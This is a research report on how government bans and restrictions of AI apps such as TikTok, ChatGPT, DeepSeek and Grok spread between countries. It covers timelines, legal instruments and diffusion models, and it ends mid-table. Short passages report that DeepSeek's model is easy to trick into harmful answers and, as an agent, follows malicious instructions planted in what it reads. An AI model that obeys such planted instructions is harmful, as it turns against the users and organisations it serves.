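# How bans on AI apps spread between governments, and what that predicts for rules on frontier models

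## What an AI restriction is and what it means for one to spread

In late January 2025 a free chatbot from DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, rose to the top of Apple's app store in the United States. Within about two weeks governments on four continents had restricted it. The chatbot ran on R1, a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write). DeepSeek said R1 matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Investors took this claim seriously enough that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17% of its market value in a day.

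*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) gives the fullest record of how governments responded to DeepSeek. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The Pentagon blocked the chatbot on its unclassified network, and South Korean ministries blocked it on theirs. Japan's government restricted its use by officials, and Canada's chief information officer recommended that federal departments do the same. Australia had taken DeepSeek off all government systems by 5 February, according to Insurance Journal.

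These governments acted within days of one another, even though they have different laws and different relations with China, and the officials who made the decisions held different posts. Each government may have reacted independently to the same news, or some may have acted because others had. Telling these possibilities apart requires clear terms, since people have used the word "ban" for several different measures.

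### The forms a restriction takes

A market block is an order that forbids a company to offer a service to a country's general public or to process the public's data. Italy's block on DeepSeek came from the Garante, the national privacy regulator, which enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The Garante had already blocked ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, for some weeks in 2023. It first asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether the data was stored on servers in China. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, had withdrawn its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website, and issued its order two days after its first letter.

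A market block depends on someone carrying it out. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the privacy regulator's request, while existing users kept access. Downloads resumed about ten weeks later, after the company accepted the regulator's corrections. In Berlin, DeepSeek ignored the privacy commissioner's request to withdraw its app or change its data practices. The commissioner then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, but both companies left it in their stores.

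A device ban is an order that bars an app or model from government devices, networks or purchases but leaves the public free to use it. The state is acting as an employer and an owner of computers, so it does not have to show that the company has broken a law. Whoever runs the machines or is responsible for their security usually issues the ban. In Belgium, a minister, Vanessa Matz, ordered federal staff to uninstall DeepSeek after a risk assessment by the national cybersecurity centre. In Virginia, the governor, Glenn Youngkin, signed an executive order that applied to state agencies and public universities. Security agencies, chief information officers and the administrators of parliaments have also issued bans.

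Device bans vary in scope. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models for work or personal use, which goes beyond government equipment. India's finance ministry advised its officials against using AI tools in general on office computers, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Because that advice applies to AI tools from any company, it is debatable whether it should be counted as a DeepSeek ban.

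A purchasing ban is the part of a device ban that works through procurement, and American law handles it separately. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a council of federal agencies can recommend two kinds of orders, according to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Removal orders take a product off agencies' information systems, and exclusion orders keep a product or its supplier out of their purchases. The Department of Homeland Security can issue these orders for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies, according to *Off the Supply Chain*, a guide to the act by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

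In October 2026 Homeland Security used this power to order civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, including products that other firms had built on DeepSeek's models, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek. But purchasing rules can reach private companies that sell to the government. The department's procurement guidance, for example, applies the federal ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, to contractors' equipment as well as the government's.

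In an official warning, a public body tells people that a product carries a risk but leaves them to decide whether to use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the use of DeepSeek a "personal choice" and warned that whatever people typed would go to China. Luxembourg's privacy regulator advised people never to enter personal or confidential data. Christakis and Raj consider such direct appeals to the public unusual for privacy regulators. They attribute them to the regulators' limited power over a company that had no office in the EU and might not cooperate.

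Some warnings carry legal duties. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), said its warning about products that send data to China was not a direct ban, but organisations under the Czech cybersecurity act had to include the threat in their risk analyses and respond to it. A warning can also be a step towards a ban. After NÚKIB issued a narrower warning about DeepSeek, the Czech government banned the company's products from state administration.

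Reports often fail to distinguish these forms of restriction. For example, Associated Press' *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025) described the Italian and Australian measures as similar steps to the Czech one. But Australia's measure still let people use the chatbot at home, while Italy's order targeted that kind of use. A count of "countries that banned DeepSeek" that includes both combines different policies and makes each look more widespread than it was.

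### The app and the open weights

It also matters which DeepSeek product an order covers. Christakis explains in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that whatever a user types in the app or on the website goes directly to the company's servers in China. No European branch handles the data first, and Chinese national security law can compel the company to disclose it.

DeepSeek also published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Its licence lets anyone download them and run the model on their own computers, so the model is said to have open weights. A hospital that runs R1 on its own server, with no outside connections, sends nothing to DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

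Christakis lists several risks that remain when the model runs locally, because they are in its weights. Users can trick it into harmful answers more easily than they can leading American models. When it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software, it is more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. It also still censors political subjects. In addition, some of the many altered copies that other people have put online can run hidden code when a user loads them.

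Authorities differ on which uses of DeepSeek they restrict. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* exempts the company's open-source models if they run locally and cannot communicate with its servers. The University of Idaho, applying guidance from the US Department of Energy, barred both the app and downloadable open weights from the department's devices. Under the American order of October 2026, agencies must now find DeepSeek's models inside other companies' products. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects that to be hard.

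The scope of an order is a clue to the reason for it. Concern about data reaching China justifies banning the app, but not a model that runs offline. An authority that bans both must have another concern, perhaps about flaws in the model or where it comes from, unless it wanted a rule that was easy to enforce.

### What counts as spread

Political scientists call the spread of a policy between governments "policy diffusion". Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, say that diffusion occurs when one country's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, pairs this with a more general definition from the sociologist Strang, in which one adoption changes the probability that the remaining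 non-adopters will adopt.

Strang's version is the easier one to apply. Take a government that has no ban, say Belgium's, and consider the chance that it will adopt one this month. Then ask what that chance would have been if Australia had never acted. In symbols, Australia's ban has diffused to Belgium only if

P(Belgium bans | Australia has banned) ≠ P(Belgium bans | Australia has not banned),

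with all other circumstances the same. The difference can run in either direction. A ban that works badly or embarrasses the minister who ordered it may make the next government less likely to follow, and this too is diffusion.

Gilardi insists that diffusion is a process, distinct from convergence, which is only the fact that policies grow more alike. Two identical orders issued a week apart therefore need not involve any diffusion. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) studies the public lists in which governments record the AI systems they use. It treats the clustering of similar registers in time and place as only a hint of diffusion, because governments with similar administrative problems may arrive at similar instruments on their own.

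How might one government's choice affect another's? Suppose that within a single month most households on a street install the same burglar alarm.

Learning means that a government adopts a policy because another government's findings or results have changed its estimate of the policy's merits. A family learns in the same way when it buys a burglar alarm after hearing that a neighbour's alarm drove off a thief.

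Emulation means that a government adopts a policy because peers it respects have it, regardless of the policy's results. It is like a family buying an alarm because all the well-regarded households have one and going without has begun to look careless.

Alliance pressure means that a government adopts a policy because a security patron, a stronger state it relies on for defence, demands the policy or seems likely to reward it. In the alarm example, this is like the family's insurer requiring an alarm as a condition of cover.

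Competition means that a government adopts, weakens or avoids a policy so that it doesn't lose business to other jurisdictions. Similarly, a landlord fits an alarm because tenants have started to choose houses that have one.

Domestic politics means that a government adopts a policy because voters, parties, agencies or companies at home want it. It is like a household that gets an alarm because one parent has argued for it for years and finally won.

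Governments may also adopt similar restrictions without influencing one another, because the same event prompts each of them to act. Such an event is called a common shock, and DeepSeek's sudden popularity is an obvious candidate. A common shock can produce as tight a cluster of decisions as diffusion can, even though no diffusion has taken place.

Domestic politics is the only one of the five explanations that is not a mechanism of diffusion. Simmons and colleagues recognise four such mechanisms: learning, emulation, competition and coercion, which includes alliance pressure. They treat decisions that each government makes independently, for its own reasons, as the null hypothesis that any claim of diffusion has to reject. Domestic politics falls under that null hypothesis. It can explain why a particular government was inclined to restrict a Chinese chatbot, but by itself it has trouble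 explaining timing. If a dozen governments act in the same fortnight, something must have prompted them all, either a common shock or one another's example.

Domestic and foreign causes can also be hard to separate. A minister who already wants a ban may point to a foreign one to win over a reluctant cabinet. The foreign ban has then raised the chance of adoption, even though the motive was domestic. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2019) argue in *The politics of policy diffusion* that the usual model, in which officials assess how policies have worked abroad, gives little attention to this kind of politics.

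The four mechanisms also overlap. Learning can be careless or mistaken. Simmons and colleagues point out that officials with little time tend to look at a few conspicuous cases, and that the more they rely on such shortcuts, the closer their learning comes to emulation. Emulation in turn can be hard to tell from pressure when the respected peer is also the powerful one. Gilardi describes emulation as a shift in the burden of proof as a policy becomes widely accepted. The first government to ban an app has to justify the ban, but once bans are common, a government without one may have to explain why.

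The question is which of these explanations accounts for the restrictions on DeepSeek and earlier apps, and whether the answer carries over to rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such rules might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious incidents to a regulator. If governments restricted DeepSeek because they learned from one another's findings, good evidence that a frontier model is dangerous might lead many of them to act quickly. If they were following Washington, agreement on frontier models would depend heavily on what Washington wants. If they were responding to a common shock, agreement might have to wait for another one.

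The answer also might not carry over to rules on frontier models, because those rules can bind a country's own leading companies. A government that fears losing those companies' business to a neighbour with looser rules has a reason to hold back. That reason hardly applied to DeepSeek, because a government gives up very little by removing a foreign chatbot from its officials' phones.

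## The bans in order, from ChatGPT and TikTok to DeepSeek

Between late 2022 and late 2026, governments restricted TikTok, ChatGPT, DeepSeek's chatbot and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The table below lists the main decisions by the date an authority made them, which was sometimes weeks before anyone outside the authority heard about them. This delay matters when judging whether one government followed another, because a government can't copy an order it doesn't know about.

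| Date | Government | Instrument | Issuing body | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Nov 2022 | South Dakota | TikTok device ban | Governor | Chinese state access to users' data |
| 29 Dec 2022 | United States | TikTok device ban, by statute | Congress | National security |
| 23 Feb 2023 | European Commission | TikTok device ban | Commission's management board | Cybersecurity |
| 27 Feb 2023 | Canada | TikTok device ban | Treasury Board | Risk to privacy and security |
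| 16 Mar 2023 | United Kingdom | TikTok device ban | Cabinet Office | Precaution over government data |
| 30 Mar 2023 | Italy | ChatGPT market block | Privacy regulator (Garante) | No legal basis for training on personal data; no age check |
| 4 Apr 2023 | Australia | TikTok device ban | Attorney-General | Data collection; exposure to a foreign government's orders |
| 24 Jan 2025 | US Navy | DeepSeek ban, including personal use | Department of the Navy | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin |
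| 28 Jan 2025 | US Department of Defense | DeepSeek network block | Defense Information Systems Agency | Risk of defence data reaching China |
| 29 Jan 2025 | India | Advice against all AI tools on office devices | Finance ministry | Confidentiality of documents |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek market block | Privacy regulator (Garante) | Inadequate answers about personal data |
| 31 Jan 2025 | Texas | DeepSeek device ban | Governor | Chinese data collection |
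| 31 Jan to 3 Feb 2025 | Taiwan | DeepSeek device ban | Digital ministry, then cabinet | Security; data reaching China |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Australia | DeepSeek device ban | Department of Home Affairs | National security risk |
| Early Feb 2025 | South Korea | DeepSeek blocks, ministry by ministry | Defence, foreign, trade and interior ministries | Data collection and leaks |
| By 6 Feb 2025 | Netherlands | DeepSeek device ban | Central government | Espionage |
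| 7 Feb 2025 | Canada | Recommendation to restrict DeepSeek | Chief Information Officer | Privacy |
| By 7 Feb 2025 | Japan | DeepSeek restriction on ministries | Central government | Handling of personal data |
| 10 Feb 2025 | New York | DeepSeek device ban | Governor | Foreign surveillance |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Virginia | DeepSeek device ban | Governor | Threat from the Chinese Communist Party |
| Feb 2025 (uncertain) | Belgium | DeepSeek device ban | Minister for government modernisation | Prevention |
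| 9 Jul 2025 | Czech Republic | DeepSeek ban in state administration | Government | Data security |
| 10 Jan 2026 | Indonesia | Grok market block | Communications ministry | Sexual images of real people |
| 11 Jan 2026 | Malaysia | Grok market block | Communications regulator | Sexual images of real people |
| 24 Jul 2026 | United States | DeepSeek removal and purchasing ban | Department of Homeland Security | Data reaching China; possible malware |

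### TikTok, 2020 to 2023

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is based in Beijing, and officials abroad feared that Chinese law could force it to hand over users' data or shape what users saw. India acted early and went furthest. Its IT ministry blocked TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps for the whole public on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on the border. President Trump tried to ban TikTok in the United States that August, but courts stopped him.

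Western governments settled on device bans instead. The US Army and Navy had barred TikTok from their phones in December 2019, and Nebraska removed it from state devices in August 2020, but few others followed for two years. On 15 November 2022, FBI director Christopher Wray told a House committee that the FBI had national security concerns about the app. Two weeks later Kristi Noem, the governor of South Dakota, banned it from state devices. South Carolina, Maryland and Texas had acted by 7 December. Reuters counted nineteen states that had at least partly blocked TikTok on their devices before Christmas.

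The Senate then passed a device ban without opposition on 14 December, and President Biden signed it into law on 29 December as part of the annual spending act. On 27 February 2023, the White House budget office gave agencies thirty days to remove the app.

The European Commission had already told its staff on 23 February to delete TikTok from work devices, and from personal phones that they used for Commission email and apps. The Canadian government announced its ban on the same day as the White House instructions. Belgium followed on 10 March, Britain on 16 March and New Zealand's Parliament on 17 March. Australia acted on 4 April, forty days after the Commission, and was the last of the five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership to do so.

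Some of these measures were narrower or broader than a government-wide ban on TikTok. New Zealand's ban covered only devices with access to Parliament's network and left ministries to decide for themselves. The French government banned recreational apps, including both TikTok and Netflix, from officials' work phones. The Dutch government discouraged officials from installing apps from any country with an offensive cyber programme aimed at the Netherlands, without naming any company.

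Two years later, the Netherlands banned civil servants from using DeepSeek, and a government spokesperson justified the ban by the same policy on countries with such programmes, according to Insurance Journal. Australia likewise used the same instrument for both apps, a mandatory direction under its protective security rules. In Georgia, the state's emergency management agency added DeepSeek to a list of banned platforms that already included other Chinese apps, according to Christakis and Raj. The TikTok bans had left behind lists, rules and officials responsible for them, which made it easy to ban the next Chinese app. This also makes it harder to count which governments followed others in 2025. A government that applied its own standing rule to DeepSeek may not have been influenced by its neighbours that winter, even if it had copied the rule from them in 2023.

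### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023, six days after France's ban on recreational apps. This was a market block on an American product, based on privacy law. According to Christakis and Raj, the Garante's grounds were that OpenAI had told people too little about how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training its model on that data, produced inaccurate statements about people and did not check users' ages. The Garante gave the company twenty days to respond. OpenAI itself switched ChatGPT off for users in Italy, and restored it about four weeks later after making changes.

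Other regulators looked into ChatGPT but did not copy the block, although they could all read the Garante's reasons and those in the EU enforced the same law. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April, and Spain's regulator opened one on 13 April. On the same day as Spain, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT.

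Nearly the same thing happened in 2025. Christakis and Raj count investigations in twelve other EU countries after the Garante blocked DeepSeek, none of which led to a block like Italy's. Judging by their own entries, "investigation" is too strong a word for several of the twelve. For Belgium, Portugal and Spain, they record a consumer organisation's complaint to the regulator. Lithuania's and Luxembourg's regulators warned users, while Ireland's and Croatia's sent requests for information, as the Garante had done. Greece's regulator opened an investigation on 6 February, a week after a civil society group asked for one, and several German regulators began a joint one on 14 February. On 12 February, the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general.

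Italy's decisions led to questions, complaints and a committee elsewhere, but the block itself did not spread on either occasion. Device bans spread to many governments in both 2023 and 2025. Any explanation of why restrictions cluster has to account for this difference. The fame of the first case can't explain it, since Italy's blocks were front-page news.

### DeepSeek, January to July 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Christakis and Raj date the release to 27 January, the day the stock market fell, but the US Navy had already ruled out using the models "in any capacity" in a memorandum of 24 January. The Navy cited concerns about the models' origin and use but gave no technical finding.

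The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, began to block DeepSeek on 28 January, after Pentagon staff had been using the chatbot for about two days. On 30 January the administrator of the House of Representatives told congressional staff that DeepSeek was not authorised for official use. He said criminals were already using DeepSeek's name to spread malicious software, a reason that had little to do with China. NASA's chief AI officer barred agency data from the service on 31 January.

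The public learned of several of these early decisions only after a delay. CNBC reported the Navy's memorandum on 28 January, and Bloomberg reported the Pentagon's block on 30 January. India's finance ministry wrote its advice against AI tools on 29 January, and Reuters reported it on 5 February. The Garante was almost certainly reacting to DeepSeek's sudden success when it sent the company its first letter on 28 January, and so was India's finance ministry, whose memorandum named ChatGPT first. The first government actions therefore look like separate reactions to one event.

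From 31 January on, this is harder to say because each new ban was international news. That day, Texas governor Greg Abbott announced a ban on DeepSeek and several Chinese social media apps. Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies not to use DeepSeek, and the cabinet confirmed the ban on 3 February. Taiwanese officials cited the risk of data ending up in China, and also DeepSeek's political censorship, which most other governments did not raise. Australia's ban came on 4 February.

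South Korea's foreign, trade, defence and interior ministries each blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, without a single order covering them all. The country's intelligence service gave its reasons afterwards, on 9 February, saying that DeepSeek collected identifying information such as typing patterns, used everything people entered to train its model, and could send chat records to servers of Chinese companies. The privacy regulator separately agreed with DeepSeek to suspend public downloads on 15 February.

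Three American governors' offices had acted by then. In New York, Kathy Hochul banned the app on 10 February from devices that the state's technology office manages. Glenn Youngkin signed Virginia's order a day later. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025) quotes him on the need to protect the state's "operations and information from the Chinese Communist Party". The order, *EO 46* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), gave state employees and contractors one day, until 12 February, to delete the app. It also barred anyone, including visitors on their own phones, from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks.

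Youngkin's order contained more technical argument than most. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists the security studies behind it, which found that the app sent data without encryption, that users could easily trick the model into ignoring its safety rules, and that it failed to block harmful requests. The order also mentioned code that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the United States bars from its market. Oregon's technology office, in a memorandum of 12 February, relied instead on the app's stated collection of users' typing rhythms.

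The other states took different routes. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) contrasts Texas, New York and Virginia, where the executive branch led, with Georgia and Kansas, where legislators introduced bills against DeepSeek and other Chinese models. Tennessee and Arkansas acted on 6 March, an Alabama agency acted on 26 March, and the Kansas bill was approved on 8 April. Arkansas's announcement also covered the Chinese social media apps RedNote and Lemon8.

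Some companies also restricted DeepSeek, though they were under no order to do so. In Australia, the telephone companies Telstra, Optus and TPG kept it off work devices after the government's announcement. Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and SoftBank did the same in Japan, and Samsung and LG restricted the app on their networks in South Korea. These decisions aren't government bans, but they show that a ban on government devices can influence what private companies allow.

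National bans then slowed sharply, although DeepSeek's servers stayed in China and Chinese law did not change. Denmark's Parliament banned DeepSeek on the devices it issues on 4 March, according to Christakis and Raj. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions barred its staff from the service in a policy that became public in May, while the British government as a whole left its advice unchanged. The Czech government's ban of 9 July is the last national one in the 2025 record. The main wave lasted about three weeks, and a few more bans followed over the next five months.

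### Dates and labels that need correcting

Sources disagree about several of these dates. Christakis and Raj date Australia's ban to 25 February, but the correct date is 4 February. That is the date on the direction, the first that the Department of Home Affairs issued that year under its protective security rules, and Insurance Journal also puts the ban in early February. Christakis and Raj also say that Australian phone companies imposed their bans after the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, announced the government's, and press coverage of his announcement dates from 4 and 5 February. In a test of diffusion, the later date would make Australia appear to have followed Canada, Japan, New York and Virginia, when it acted before all of them.

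Christakis and Raj say that Belgium's ban took effect in February 2025 but don't give the day. Vanessa Matz, the minister who ordered it, took office only on 3 February, so Belgium could not have been among the very first. A test that depends on Belgium's exact place in the order would be unreliable.

The Netherlands most likely banned officials from using the app in February, and the spokesperson restated the ban in July. Christakis and Raj rely on a Dutch news report of 6 February that the government had imposed the ban, while Insurance Journal dates the spokesperson's explanation to late July. Someone who used only the later source would place the Dutch ban after the end of the wave instead of in the middle.

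The labels are as problematic as the dates. Christakis and Raj include Canada among the countries with a "government device ban", but Canada's measure was only a recommendation. It became a ban in 43 federal departments because Shared Services Canada, which runs their technology, immediately applied it to every mobile device it controlled. It remained a recommendation for other departments.

Similarly, the US Department of Energy's guidance asked only for "heightened scrutiny" of AI platforms, but the University of Idaho issued a flat prohibition in August 2025. In both cases, a lower-level office that controlled the machines made the rule stricter. Japan may be another case. The Asahi Shimbun reported a restriction on ministries, but Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshimasa Hayashi said publicly only that the ministries concerned would work together on AI services, including DeepSeek.

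India is the most overstated entry on lists of "DeepSeek bans", because it only issued advice on AI tools. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India could host DeepSeek's open model on its own servers after security checks, so India was treating the app and the weights as separate questions. A petition in the Delhi High Court sought a complete ban in February 2025, and in October the court was still asking the central government how it planned to deal with the risks.

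### Restrictions on American products

Restrictions also clustered around Grok, which, unlike DeepSeek and TikTok, is not Chinese. Around the turn of 2026, users of Musk's social network X were getting Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and described sexual deepfakes made without consent as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia's communications regulator restricted it a day later, having sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January and found that the companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The Philippines announced a block within the week.

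These were market blocks like Italy's, but they spread to other countries. Malaysia acted one day after Indonesia, but its regulator had been building its case for a week before Indonesia moved, so the timing is weak evidence of influence. The Philippines' decision is more likely to have been influenced by the earlier blocks. All three governments restored access within weeks, after the companies made commitments. British and EU regulators opened formal investigations in the same month but left the service running, much as they had with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

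The United States has also restricted a domestic product. In early 2026 the Department of Defense was in a dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, over the company's limits on how customers may use them. President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. According to the law firm Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*, the executive branch named the company a supply-chain risk and began a six-month phase-out of Claude. Anthropic challenged the measure in court. The dispute did not concern data flowing abroad, and officials had developed the language of supply-chain security largely with Chinese suppliers in mind.

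### The American order of 2026

For eighteen months after the Navy's memorandum, the United States had no government-wide rule on DeepSeek, and each agency decided for itself. The Department of Commerce was among those that blocked the service. In February 2025 two members of the House intelligence committee, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, introduced a bill to take DeepSeek off federal devices. Gottheimer called the app "a five-alarm national security fire". The bill had not passed a year later, whereas the TikTok ban was signed fifteen days after the Senate vote. Insurance Journal reports that the Trump administration was considering in April 2025 whether to bar the American public from DeepSeek, and that in December nine lawmakers asked the Pentagon to put the company on its list of firms that allegedly help the Chinese military. A law of December 2025 restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence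 agencies' national security systems.

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, issued the civilian order on the recommendation of the Federal Acquisition Security Council. It applies to 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the Departments of State and Justice, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the order's terms.

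Under the order, agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces where officials buy. They must also remove what they already have, including other firms' products built on DeepSeek's models, or ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or the separate systems for the most sensitive intelligence. An agency that wants an exception must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and propose other ways to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decides on each request. Mullin encouraged agencies that have not finished the removal to watch the traffic in and out of their networks for signs of data leaving.

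Mullin's main argument, like that of governments in early 2025, was that data would reach the Chinese state. He wrote that what American officials type could yield intelligence about people or programmes. He added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which helps explain why the order goes beyond the app. His footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security firm's analysis of the iPhone app. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that some of his concerns, such as the collection of personal data and the risk in what users type, could apply to American models too. It also notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese model in the order, though officials have similar worries about Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

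In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Bot Mutiny notes that the order does not use this accusation. If Mullin signed the order in July, the accusation came too late to be included.

Sources disagree on when the order was signed, but July is better supported than June. CyberScoop gives 26 June. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) both report 24 July as the release date on the order. An Associated Press report in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) gives late July, and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) refers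 to a July memo. The department released the notice on 19 October, and the Federal Register printed it the next day.

The order was in force for almost three months before the public knew about it. Agencies had sixty days to request exceptions. If counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, nearly four weeks before publication, though Bot Mutiny notes that the department did not say how to count it. The first order under the same supply-chain act was also published late. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) describes that order, in which the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss software company, from intelligence contracts. It took effect on 11 July 2025, and the director's office published it on 18 September. The American decision discussed here dates from July 2026, but governments that Washington had not told about it could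 not have reacted before October.

The order probably changed little in practice, since ChinaTechNews found no public sign that agencies had been running DeepSeek in working systems. China's foreign ministry still objected that Washington was stretching the idea of national security. The notice appeared four weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and AI was expected to be on the agenda.

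No other government appears to have followed the order by early December 2026. Six weeks is a short time to adopt a purchasing rule, and many of the governments most likely to follow already had similar bans. The Korea Times noted when the American news broke that South Korea's ministries had blocked DeepSeek in February 2025. The United States began its DeepSeek restrictions with the armed forces, let civilian agencies set their own policies, and adopted a common rule for those agencies about a year after the Czech Republic did.

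## How researchers tell one cause of spread from another

A common shock can cluster bans in time as tightly as diffusion can, so dates alone rarely show which one caused the bans. Researchers have developed several ways to tell the two apart, but these work much better on some policies than on others.

### Galton's problem

Political scientists call the difficulty Galton's problem, after the statistician Francis Galton. In 1889 he commented on a paper by the anthropologist Edward Tylor that compared the marriage and descent laws of many peoples. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012) recounts Galton's warning that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original". A researcher who treated each tribe as separate evidence would then count the same case more than once.

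Galton worried that copying could be mistaken for independent invention. Researchers who study diffusion can also make the reverse error and mistake independent reactions for copying. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare such reactions to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. An observer who knows only when each umbrella opened can't tell whether people were reacting to the rain or to one another. To separate the two causes statistically, researchers look for governments that face the same problem but have little exposure to the others' policies, or that have the exposure but don't face the problem.

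### The hazard model

The usual method is event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. The researcher follows each government from one period to the next until it adopts the policy and then drops it from the data, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The governments that remain are "at risk". The hazard, h_it, is the probability that government i adopts in period t if it has not done so before. A common form of the model is

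logit(h_it) = a_t + b·x_i + c·Σ_j w_ij·y_j,t−1

The left side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of adoption, ln(h/(1 − h)). A hazard of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and a logit of about −2.2. Researchers use the logit because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while the sum on the right can take any value.

The term a_t is the baseline for period t, and it is the same for every government. It includes the effect of common shocks. For example, if DeepSeek's rise to the top of the app stores made every government more likely to act that week, a_t is high for that week.

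The term b·x_i covers the government's own characteristics, such as whether it had already banned TikTok or how tense its relations with China were. It also covers domestic politics and anything else that made the government inclined to act regardless of what other governments did.

The last term represents the influence of other governments. The variable y_j,t−1 equals 1 if government j had adopted by the end of the previous period and 0 if it had not. The weight w_ij sets how much government j's adoption counts for government i. The sum is government i's exposure to the policy, and c measures how strongly exposure changes the odds of adoption. If the weights for each government add up to 1 and c is 0.7, going from no exposure to full exposure multiplies those odds by e^0.7, or about 2.

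Researchers use the previous period's adoptions because a government can't follow a decision that nobody has taken yet. Governments also can't follow a decision they don't know about, so y should stay at 0 for the United States until October 2026, when its July order became public.

The choice of weights is a hypothesis about who influences whom. For example, a researcher who thinks governments follow their neighbours might give a weight of one quarter to each of the four countries that border Belgium. In the week after the Dutch ban on DeepSeek, Belgium's exposure would then rise from 0 to 0.25. A researcher who thinks governments follow the United States would give it a weight of 1 and every other country 0, so the Dutch ban would not change Belgium's exposure. One who thinks politicians follow their own party would put the weight on governments run by allies of Belgium's governing parties.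 Researchers can estimate the same equation with each set of weights and see which fits the data best.

Gilardi describes a well-known study in which Simmons and Elkins examined how 182 countries opened or closed their economies to foreign money and trade. To test one hypothesis, they measured a country's exposure as the average policy of countries with the same main religion. For other measures, they weighted countries' policies by how much their export markets overlapped. They found that a country was more likely to change its policy when its competitors for capital, countries with the same main religion or fast-growing economies had made the same change.

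If a_t leaves out part of a common shock, or x_i leaves out a trait that neighbours share, the estimate of c picks up the omitted effect, which then looks like influence. Researchers often add a separate constant for every period and every country, but Gilardi cites a warning by Plümper and Neumayer that this does not solve every problem. Country constants account for lasting differences in policy levels between countries, but not for differences in how their policies change.

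### Smoking bans in 675 American cities

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) used this approach to test four mechanisms against one another. The study covered the years 1975 to 2000 and the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. It recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. A city contributed one observation per year for each policy until it adopted that policy. This gave 34,415 observations, and cities adopted a restriction in about 1.5% of them.

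The table shows how Shipan and Volden measured each mechanism and the estimates from a model that includes all four. The last column comes from a model in which they moved the measures back by two years. The measures have different units, so their coefficients can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Mechanism | Measure | Coefficient | Coefficient with a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
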